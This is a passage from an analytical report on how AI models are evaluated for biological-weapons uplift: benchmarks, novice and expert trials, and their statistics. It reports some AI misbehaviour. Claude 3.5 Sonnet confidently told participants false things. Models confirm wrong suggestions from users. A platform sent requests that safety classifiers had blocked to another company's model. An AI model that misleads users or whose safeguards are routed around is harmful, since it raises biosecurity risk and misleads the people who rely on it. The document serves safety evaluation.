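A correct prediction about an unpublished sequence meets the definition of new knowledge. It is a modest example, like the number for the blue dye, because the model applies known methods to a new item in a familiar class. Neither test shows whether a model could propose a new class of things to look for.

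#### OpenAI's versions

OpenAI's test with the gene-therapy virus resembles Anthropic's but measures something different. OpenAI gave its models 5,000 sequences with their measurements, allowed web search, and asked for predictions about another 1,100 sequences, while Anthropic gave no measurements from the test set. The two companies also score the predictions differently, so nobody can use these results to rank Astra against Opus 5.

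OpenAI took different precautions in its three newer tests, which also rely on unpublished laboratory data:

- For a test about mutations in a human protein, it showed the model about half of the 411 measurements and kept well-studied mutations out of the half that the model had to predict.
- For a test about viruses that infect only bacteria, it revealed the results of a 30-day experiment one day at a time, and the model had to predict which mutations would appear next.
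- For a test about interactions between proteins, the model had to rank measurements that an academic laboratory had not yet released.

Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. The ranking test gives a composite score with a threshold of 0.75. Astra scored 0.42, and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. The 30-day test penalises a model for assigning low probability to mutations that then occur, so lower scores are better. The threshold is 9.40, and Astra scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version 12.58. If the score is an average of natural logarithms, as such scores usually are, the helpful-only version would have needed to assign about 24 times as much probability (e³·¹⁸) to the mutations that occurred to reach the threshold.

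Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the gene-therapy virus task, and on the ranking test only the helpful-only version of Astra scored slightly above Sol's 0.43. Models' ability to predict unpublished results may be improving more slowly than their other skills. But noise in laboratory measurements limits how well anyone can predict these results, so it can also explain why scores haven't risen.

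The thresholds are rough. In June 2026, OpenAI used levels of concern of 50% for a protein-binding test and an 80% win rate for a DNA design test. Its September card lists the past thresholds as 30% and 90%. The difference did not affect the verdict on Astra, which scored 0.0% and 11.27%. The zero is odd, because picking one of the five candidate proteins at random would be right 20% of the time. It may be due more to how Astra answered than to what it knew about biology.

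### Can a model help biologists foresee an unfamiliar threat?

Predicting measurements is very different from recognising a danger that nobody has described. Researchers can rarely test whether a model can recognise such a danger, because they need a threat that is real, unpublished and safe to disclose soon afterwards. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes one such test. Esvelt had co-written a 299-page report on a class of biological threat that few biologists had considered. Before the report was published in December 2024, he tested whether a model would help others reach its conclusions.

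Twelve people with graduate training in biology took part. None of them knew about the report. Esvelt randomly assigned ten to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two to use web search alone. Each had one hour to answer three questions about what would happen in a hypothetical situation and why. A rubric based on the report gave up to 100 points for correct predictions and explanations.

| Who answered | Average or single score out of 100 |
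|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search | 28.5 |
| Two biologists with web search only | 43.5 |
| A magazine article from 2010, graded as if it were an answer | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, and with only two people in one group, it was unlikely to be. There are 66 possible pairs among twelve ranked participants, so a simple two-sided rank test would give a significant result at the usual 5% level only if the two without the model took the top two places or the bottom two. The study therefore cannot rule out that the model helped the biologists a good deal or that it hindered them. It does show that ten trained biologists with this model mostly failed to foresee the threat.

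The transcripts suggest a reason. Sonnet confidently told many participants something false about the hypothetical situation, and most of them accepted it and based their answers on it. Esvelt kept asking the model to give examples and reconsider its answers, whether or not they were right. His conversation scored 80.2 points, although he stopped after 15 minutes.

It is hard to tell how much of that score came from the model and how much from Esvelt's questioning. Esvelt tried not to give anything away, but he knew which topics mattered and could avoid the rest, and he acknowledges that he may have given hints. Haiku's score of 5 shows that his questions alone did not supply the answers, though he could not be sure that he had helped both models equally. To separate the two contributions, someone who doesn't know the answer could ask the model a fixed list of neutral follow-up questions.

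The grading may also be biased. Sonnet extracted the relevant phrases from every answer, and five more copies of Sonnet graded them. Sonnet also wrote the summary that scored 80.2, and a model may favour its own phrasing. Human graders who did not know the source of each answer would have been a useful check. The gap between 80 and 28 is probably too large for such a bias to explain fully.

Esvelt proposes four stages based on these results. In the first, a model can't reason about a threat. In the second, it can do so only when questioned by someone who already knows of the threat. In the third, it may reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know of it, and in the fourth, to an unskilled user. He places Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. The stages are useful as a warning system because the successor to a model that needs an informed questioner might not need one. But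 they are based on one threat and two models, and Esvelt notes that a new model could skip a stage.

Researchers can't repeat the test on today's models with the same threat, because the report is public and a correct answer could now be retrieval. For future tests, Esvelt suggests using some models to explore many lines of questioning and others to read the transcripts in a secure setting. Biologists would first train the models that read the transcripts to recognise a threat that only those biologists know about.

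### Cases that resist sorting

**Recombined facts.** The 2024 report reached a conclusion that was not already in print, although much of its material was. If new knowledge means any correct statement that no source contains, it includes a great deal of trivia. Suppose a ferry timetable shows that the first boat arrives at noon, and a town's website lists the market's closing time as eleven. No source may state that ferry passengers always miss the market, but anyone with both pages would see it. Researchers can separate such cases from real discoveries by giving specialists the same sources and the same amount of time as the model. If the specialists draw the conclusion too, the model has saved them the search; otherwise, it has contributed something of its own. The 2024 report would probably pass this test, since all 43 people who wrote it and an accompanying article at first doubted its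 central claim.

A model may also produce a new result using a method that a person supplied. In a protein-design study at Anthropic, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) put the working knowledge of a design campaign into one long prompt, without specifying design choices for any particular target. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview then worked on 16 targets for 24 to 48 hours each, with no human involvement in the design decisions. A working protein from such a campaign would be a new result, but a user without that prompt might not get it. A study should therefore record the source of both the know-how and the answer.

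Outsiders cannot search a commercial model's training data, and even the developer may not recognise an answer that appears there in different words. OpenAI describes some of its tacit-knowledge questions as answerable only by tracking down a paper's authors or having tried the procedure. A model that gets them right may have worked out the answer or learned it from an obscure source, and its score doesn't show which.

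Dates help show whether a model could have recalled a result from its training data. The version of Sonnet in Esvelt's study came out in October 2024, before the report did. In cybersecurity, OpenAI suspected that leaked knowledge had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so recall cannot account for all of its advantage. Publication dates are less reliable in biology, because results often circulate in talks, theses and preprints before the paper appears. Data that have never left the laboratory are safer, but only until someone publishes them or a model's developer trains on them.

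A search can't distinguish new knowledge from invented facts, because it finds neither. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about a harmless subject, of which 940 are published and correct, 10 are correct and new, and 50 are invented. A perfect search would fail to find 60 statements, and only 10 of those (17%) would be new knowledge. A team that counted all 60 as new would report six times as many discoveries as the model had made.

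The model's tone doesn't help distinguish a discovery from a fabrication. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, even though it was more accurate overall. Expert graders can reject claims that contradict what they know, but they don't yet know whether a new claim is true, so they may reject a discovery or accept a plausible fabrication.

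Only a measurement can settle such a case. Measuring takes an afternoon with ink and coffee filters, but nobody should run the experiment for a claim about a weapon, so an answer that seems novel and dangerous usually can't be classified as retrieval, tailoring or new knowledge.

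## How the user's expertise changes the result

The value of a correct answer depends on who reads it. Suppose a grandfather clock stops every few hours, and both its owner and a clockmaker ask a model for advice. The owner asks why the clock stops, gets eight possible causes and can't tell which is right. The clockmaker mentions that the tick is uneven and gets two causes. The clockmaker sees at once that one of them can't apply to this kind of clock. Fixing the other takes a skill that the model doesn't explain but the clockmaker already has. The clockmaker gets far more out of the model, but would probably have repaired the clock without it.

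Who gains more depends on how hard the task is. In these invented figures, each number is the chance of a successful repair:

| Task | Owner alone | Owner with model | Clockmaker alone | Clockmaker with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary clock | 5% | 25% | 85% | 95% |
| A rare clock | 0% | 1% | 20% | 50% |

On the ordinary clock, the owner gains 20 percentage points and the clockmaker only 10, because the clockmaker had little room to improve. On the rare clock, the owner gains 1 point and the clockmaker 30. A study with only one task therefore can't show whether novices or experts gain more in general.

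Expertise also affects how many of the model's mistakes the user accepts. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time, a novice who accepts every answer will be right 80% of the time. Suppose an expert catches three quarters of the wrong answers and rejects one in twenty of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, the expert accepts 76 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 94% of the accepted answers are right. The expert can ask again about the other 19.

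### When the question contains the answer

The clockmaker might also ask whether a worn suspension spring could be the cause. If the reply is yes, with an explanation, a grader will find a correct diagnosis in the conversation, but the clockmaker supplied it. An owner who had never heard of a suspension spring could not have asked about one.

When red teams employ specialists, the specialists' knowledge can influence the results of every session, often in subtle ways. A specialist may use a technical term that narrows the topic, follow up the one good suggestion out of five, or tell the model to try again when it makes a mistake. Choosing the best of ten conversations to report also draws on expertise. Esvelt, who already knew the answer, got far more out of his model than ten other biologists did.

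Researchers can measure the specialist's share by removing the model's replies and grading the specialist's messages alone with the same rubric. If the messages score 11 of 20 points and the whole conversation scores 15, the model added about 4 points. Even that may overstate the model's contribution, because the specialist may know things that never came up, so researchers should also have the specialist write down an answer before the session. The subtraction can also understate the model's contribution. If the specialist lists four possible causes and the model picks the right one, the specialist's messages already contained the answer, but the model helped by identifying it. Graders can account for this by giving the messages credit only for what the specialist asserts.

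Researchers can also plant wrong suggestions to test the model, since it may agree with whatever a confident user proposes. Suppose it confirms 90% of a specialist's correct suggestions and 70% of deliberately wrong ones. If half of the suggestions are correct, one that the model confirms has only a 56% chance of being right (0.9/1.6). A third check is to send the same messages to a much weaker model. If that model performs equally well, the messages probably contain most of the knowledge. This check works best for short exchanges, because later messages in a long conversation respond to what the first model wrote.

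These corrections are for studies that measure what the model contributes by itself. If a study is meant to measure what experts could do with the model, their knowledge belongs in the result, because real experts would bring it too. The study then has to compare experts who have the model with equally qualified experts who don't.

### The trials of 2024

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people, including experts, students and novices, to plan a hypothetical attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

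The result is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The participants used public versions with the safeguards on and ran into refusals, so the trial measured the product rather than the underlying model. With only 36 people across three conditions, it could have detected only a large difference.

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken some biology. It compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version with fewer safeguards. Graders marked the answers out of 10. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts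 and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

"Not significant" may say more about the size of the trial than about the model. Suppose individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and half of the 50 experts had the model. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is:

2 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.57

If the true gain were 0.88, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. It would need about 80 people in each group to find one 80% of the time. The experts' measured gain was larger than the novices' (0.88 versus 0.25), even though novices supposedly have the most to gain, but the difference between the two gains is even more uncertain than either figure.

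Both trials used models that are now several generations old, so they are useful mainly for their designs.

### Anthropic's trials, from novices to biologists with PhDs

Anthropic has run more of these trials than anyone else has reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it compared, presumably because OpenAI's trial was by then too old to include. Anthropic uses the internet as its baseline because it is the alternative people can reach most easily.

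In early 2025, Anthropic tested models that preceded Claude 4 and found that novices did somewhat better with a model, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In the trial of the Claude 4 models that spring, people with the model scored much higher than those without it. Each group had only 8 to 10 contractors, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards partly because of this result.

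Later trials recruited biologists with PhDs, who wrote detailed virology protocols instead of general plans. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. The 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview involved 33 biologists. The average score was 64% with a model and 37% without, a statistically significant difference.

These results look very different depending on whether one subtracts or divides. The last row comes from a study of novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which people answered test questions:

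| Who took part | Internet only | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs, Mythos Preview trials | 37% | 64% | 27 points | 1.7 |
| Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues | about 5% | about 17% | 12 points | 3.4 |

The novices have the larger ratio but the smaller difference. The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. People who score 37% without help can multiply their score by at most 2.7, because the maximum is 100%, while people who score 5% could improve twentyfold. The tasks in the two rows differ too much for the table to rank the groups, but it shows how novices can gain the most as a ratio without gaining the most percentage points. A study should report the scores with and without help so that readers can calculate both measures.

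#### From fewer mistakes to a complete protocol

Anthropic's graders also counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to make a protocol fail. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures when biologists used Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. No participant produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial about a catastrophic scenario, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

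People who used Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those who used the older and generally weaker Opus model. With so few participants, a difference of one mistake could easily be due to which people happened to be in each group.

The drop from an average of 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 would matter more than it seems to, if it is real. If critical failures occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events), and the chance of a protocol with none rises from e⁻⁶·⁶, or 0.14%, to e⁻⁴·³, or 1.4%. Reducing the average by a third therefore makes a flawless protocol ten times as likely. But even at 1.4%, there is an 87% chance that ten people would produce no flawless protocol between them, so a small trial without one is weak evidence of how close the participants are as a group. Real mistakes probably cluster, with some people making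 many and others few, which would make flawless protocols more common at the same average.

A PhD in biology doesn't make someone an expert in every branch of it. In this trial, a biologist who has never worked with viruses may be closer to a novice than to a virologist, so a study needs to state its experts' specialties.

More recently, Anthropic has relied less on controlled trials. It ran none with people for Opus 5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it based its judgement on CB-2 mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, who found that the model fell short on strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Only three experts assessed its help with chemical weapons. Asking specialists is a better way to detect weak scientific judgement than scoring answers with a rubric, and Anthropic needs their opinion for a threshold that concerns world-leading specialists. But a red-teaming session can't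 measure uplift without a comparison group, and with only three experts, the overall impression could change if one of them changed their mind.

### Novices with several models

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, ran a much longer study of novices. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English or film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 with science or engineering backgrounds did programming tasks in biology, usually one each. All participants described themselves as biology novices.

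In the model condition, participants could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the public safeguards in place. In the internet-only control condition, they had to switch off the AI summaries in Google's search results, so this baseline is closer to the internet before chatbots than to a search page today. The ten non-scientists alternated between the two conditions from task to task. This controls for differences between people, but anything a participant learned from a model could help on the next internet-only task and make the gain look smaller than it was.

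Novices with models were roughly three and a half times as accurate as novices without them, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The headline result is higher, at 4.16 times with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but in the body of the paper that interval belongs to an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, which correspond to an accuracy of 18%, close to the reported figure. At a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12% and 27%, so the gain is still large and clearly not due to chance.

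#### Better than experts?

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, while virologists averaged 22.2% and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the figures were 41.3%, 31.0% and 10.4%, in the same order. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% while novices with models scored 25.3%.

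The comparison favours the novices, who had models and up to 90 minutes for each question. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes. The study therefore shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can do better on some tests than an expert with less time and no model. It doesn't show that expertise stops mattering once everyone has a model, because Zhang and colleagues didn't give the models to any experts.

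#### Worse than the models alone

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% and those novices scored 42.2%.

A novice who can't tell good advice from bad may reject good advice. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a user replaces a random 30% of its answers with guesses that are right 5% of the time. The user's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report some signs of this. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to do better. But some of the gap between participants and models may exist because people could choose weaker models than the ones used for the comparison score. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which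 came out halfway through the study.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is the clearest exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. That may be true, but a few participants also found the test's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. This result is therefore the weakest evidence that novices improve on the model.

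Participants also reported how confident they were. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models. The models made people's confidence a somewhat better guide to their accuracy, but more than half of the answers they were certain of were still wrong, and in a laboratory they would probably have acted on those answers.

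#### The task where the models didn't help

In a long virology task, participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. They suggest that the models could add less because participants had to read the right literature rather than find it.

If this explanation is right, the task was also a small test of how expertise affects the result. Knowing which paper matters is part of being an expert, and the models' advantage disappeared once novices had that knowledge. An expert might therefore gain little from a model on the same task. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one task with about 15 participants, and the instructions left out part of what the graders had meant to mark.

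#### How much trouble the safeguards caused

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they used a language model to label written comments that mentioned difficulty, so participants who met a refusal but didn't write about it count as having had no trouble. The labels also look unreliable. The same method labelled about 22% of participants in the control condition as having commented on a model's refusal, although they had no model to use. The higher scores are better evidence that the safeguards left plenty of help available, but they come from test questions, most of which warrant refusal less than an open request for a weapon does.

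### What experts' transcripts add

The conversations that the New York Times reported in April 2026 came from expert users. According to The Star, scientists shared more than a dozen with the Times, which showed them to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, found some of the models' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Another, Jens Kuhn, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

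The companies denied that such answers would let someone cause harm. Google added that its newest models no longer answered the more serious requests.

Kuhn and the companies may disagree less than it seems, because Kuhn was thinking of a skilled biologist and the companies wrote of "someone". Detail that is useless to a novice can be useful to a person who can supply the rest. One of the scientists who shared a conversation said that the answer contained errors but could still have helped a malicious user considerably. That may be true, but he could see the errors, and a novice might follow them. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could do the work at all, but worried about experienced people with the same tools. Graders should be told which user to imagine, because two careful graders who imagine different users can reach opposite verdicts on the same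 transcript.

The transcripts lack a comparison group and are selective, because the scientists chose what to ask and which conversations to share. Still, the transcripts establish that models gave answers that specialists took seriously.

The same report mentions a physician in India whom police arrested in August 2025 on suspicion of planning an attack with a toxin. An investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-assisted search. OpenAI responded that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already online. A physician is neither a novice nor an expert in this field, and few trials include people with this intermediate level of expertise.

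### Scientists who used Claude in practice

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. All the users were working scientists or platforms that served them. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. They used the models from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

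Two of the cases concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the platform that sent the request later sent such requests to another company's model. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined the work to two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical, such as data analysis and study design.

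In a third case, a user had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The classifiers did not block it because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxin research with largely medical aims and also went mostly unhindered. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were scientists working on new compounds.

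In these cases, scientists wanted a model's help with analysis, planning and writing, much of which they could presumably have done themselves. The benefit would then be saved time, which a correctness score doesn't measure. If an expert produces an equally good design in an hour with the model and in two weeks without it, both designs get the same score. A trial with experts should therefore record hours of work as well as scores, and perhaps how many alternatives the expert had time to consider.

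Without a comparison group, Anthropic could judge the size of the benefit only by reading the conversations. The five cases are also a selected sample. In a separate 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't present the five cases as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. They do show that trained scientists with laboratories seek out these models even where the developer tries to block them, which makes experts a realistic group to test.

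### What trials confined to novices miss

Researchers have good reasons to test novices, who are easier to recruit than experts and far more numerous. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report on a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents thought the chief threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. A novice trial also matches CB-1 and OpenAI's High level, which both concern people with a basic technical background.

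But the survey records opinions about which group matters most, and an uplift trial alone can't settle that question. The number of extra successes that a model causes in a group is:

extra successes = people who try × (chance with the model − chance without it)

A model can add more successes among a few experts than among many novices, even if it raises the novices' chance of success by a larger factor. Suppose 10,000 amateurs and 50 professionals try to repair a very difficult clock. If a model raises the amateurs' chance of success from 0.01% to 0.04%, it adds 3 successes on average. If it raises the professionals' chance from 40% to 50%, it adds 5. A trial with only amateurs would find the fourfold increase but miss the professionals' larger contribution. With 100,000 amateurs, the model would add 30 successes among them, so the comparison also depends on how many people in each group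 will try, which neither group's success rate measures.

A novice trial can also make a model's maximum capability look lower than it is. If novices fail because they ask the wrong questions or overrule good advice, the model may be able to give much more help than they got from it. Testing the model alone reveals some of this capability, but a model alone has no laboratory experience and can't notice when its advice doesn't fit what is on the bench. Novice trials provide very little evidence about CB-2, which concerns a well-resourced team, or about the part of OpenAI's Critical level that concerns experts. Trials of physical work have the same gap, since the largest randomised one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), also recruited only novices.

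To find out how expertise changes uplift, a study needs four groups doing the same tasks in the same time: novices and experts, each with and without the model. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains:

(experts with model − experts without) − (novices with model − novices without)

Detecting a difference of a given size between the two groups' gains takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a gain of that size in one group, because each of the four averages adds its own random error. Recruiting hundreds of novices is feasible, as Amazon's study with 527 participants shows, but hundreds of virologists would be much harder to find. Researchers can manage with fewer experts by having each one do some tasks with the model and others without it, in random order, so that differences in general ability don't distort the comparison. They also need tasks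 on which experts fail fairly often without help. If experts already score 90%, their scores can rise by at most 10 percentage points, however capable the model is.

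## From written steps to laboratory work

A repair manual explains how to straighten a bicycle wheel by tightening the spokes on one side and loosening them on the other until the rim no longer wobbles. The instructions are correct, but many people make the wheel worse the first time they follow them. The manual doesn't mention that an old spoke may twist instead of tightening, or explain what to do when the wheel doesn't respond as expected.

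The author could have mentioned the twisting spoke, and a model trained on thousands of forum posts might well bring it up. But more text wouldn't teach a reader how a spoke feels just before it gets too tight. Writers on biosecurity often call both the omitted detail and the feel tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) stresses the small decisions and fixes left out of a paper's methods section, while Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses muscle memory and learning from a mentor. A model might supply many of those decisions and fixes, but little of what people learn through practice or from a mentor.

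A physical trial can test this. Researchers give novices a laboratory, harmless materials and a goal, let some of them use a model, and measure what each person produces.

### A ten-person pilot

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no experience in biology labs. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. All ten attempted the same routine three-day procedure with low-risk materials, and anyone who failed could try again.

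| Result | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with the model did better by every measure, but only by one or two people. With five people in each group, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples) gives a significant result only if the groups differ by at least four people. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet group wasn't relying on the internet alone, which may have narrowed the gap.

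The researchers' observations were more useful than the counts. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that participants could talk to and show things on camera. It often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but participants said its answers were so detailed that sifting through them slowed the work. A grader who only read those answers might well have given them extra marks for the detail.

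Romero-Severson and colleagues also set out what makes a good task for such a trial:

- It has to be safe, which means that no likely mistake can turn harmless materials into a hazard.
- Hardly anyone should be able to finish it without a model.
- The equipment and setting should match those of the attacker whom the researchers have in mind.
- Participants should be able to start each segment even if they failed the one before.
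- Instruments should measure the outcome, so that it doesn't depend on an observer's opinion.

Their own procedure did badly on the second criterion, because three of the five people without a model finished it.

They doubt that trials like this can rely on statistical significance at all, and would rather record in detail how people use the model. They suggest that the number of people given the model should be about one divided by the chance that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would need 100 people. This seems too few for their stated purpose of detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time, because 37% of trials with 100 people would produce no successes (0.99¹⁰⁰).

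### The eight-week trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, most of whom work at the research nonprofit Active Site, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. The participants were novices at lab work, but about half were studying or had studied a biological science.

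Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, while a firewall blocked language models and the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could use the same sources plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had their safety classifiers switched off, which would leave any trained refusals in place. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

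Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

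That measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without models (6.6%).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on the design but say the funders had no authority over it. Blinding and advance registration are also good protection against a sponsor's influence.

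### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

The *risk ratio* is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them:

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The trial doesn't show whether models reduced or increased success. The estimate is a reduction of about a fifth, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is anything from a cut of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would finish without a model, the interval covers about 16 to 172 finishing with one.

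The reason is that only nine people finished. The reported P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, at least four of the nine successes would fall in the model group about 76% of the time. A significant benefit would have required at least eight of the nine to be in that group. Two more successes there would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

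The result still rules out a gain as large as forecasters expected. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. Their expected ratio, 27/12 or 2.25, lies inside the confidence interval, but their expected gain of 15 percentage points is too large, because even a ratio of 2.62 would raise 6.6% only to about 17%. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the tasks were for both groups, but it is much less certain that they also overestimated the ratio.

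The trial also shows that if hardly anyone can finish a task alone, the model's effect is easy to detect only when it is huge. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate with the same kind of one-sided test, researchers need about 250 people in each group if the initial rate is 6.6%, but only about 31 if it is 30%. A trial with a hard task therefore also needs intermediate measures.

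### Progress short of completion

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of these, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. This task provides the best evidence of a benefit, but the researchers tested several tasks in two ways each, so one significant result could be due to chance.

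They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Suppose 50 people in the model group and 40 in the other start a task, and both groups then lose people at the same rate. The model group will be ahead at every later step, even if the model helped only with getting started. Hong and colleagues found that people with models started tasks more often. Using a statistical model of how far each person got, they estimate an 81% to 96% probability that language models helped, depending on the task.

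After the trial, the researchers also combined the data from all five tasks:

| What the ratio describes | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that models helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not estimated |
| Core sequence, using data from all tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| A typical task of this kind, using data from all tasks | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

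The intervals in the last two rows are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The first and third rows have the same upper limit by coincidence.

The 1.42 is probably the best single estimate of how much these models helped novices in the laboratory. But the researchers devised the analysis after seeing how few people finished, and it treats the five tasks as a sample from a wider family, though five is a small number to generalize from. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but no benefit is still quite possible.

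Even the top of the interval is lower than the gain on written and computer tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found novices with models to be about three and a half times as accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the participants and tasks differed, but it suggests that a large gain on such tasks can be much smaller in the laboratory.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

The effect may have been small because the models' advice was good but too hard for a beginner to carry out, or because it was wrong. The first explanation would reassure people who worry about better models, since more accurate text wouldn't help beginners much. But if the advice was wrong, their worry would remain, because developers keep making models more accurate.

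Some of Hong and colleagues' findings fit the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, as one would expect if people needed to see the work done. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

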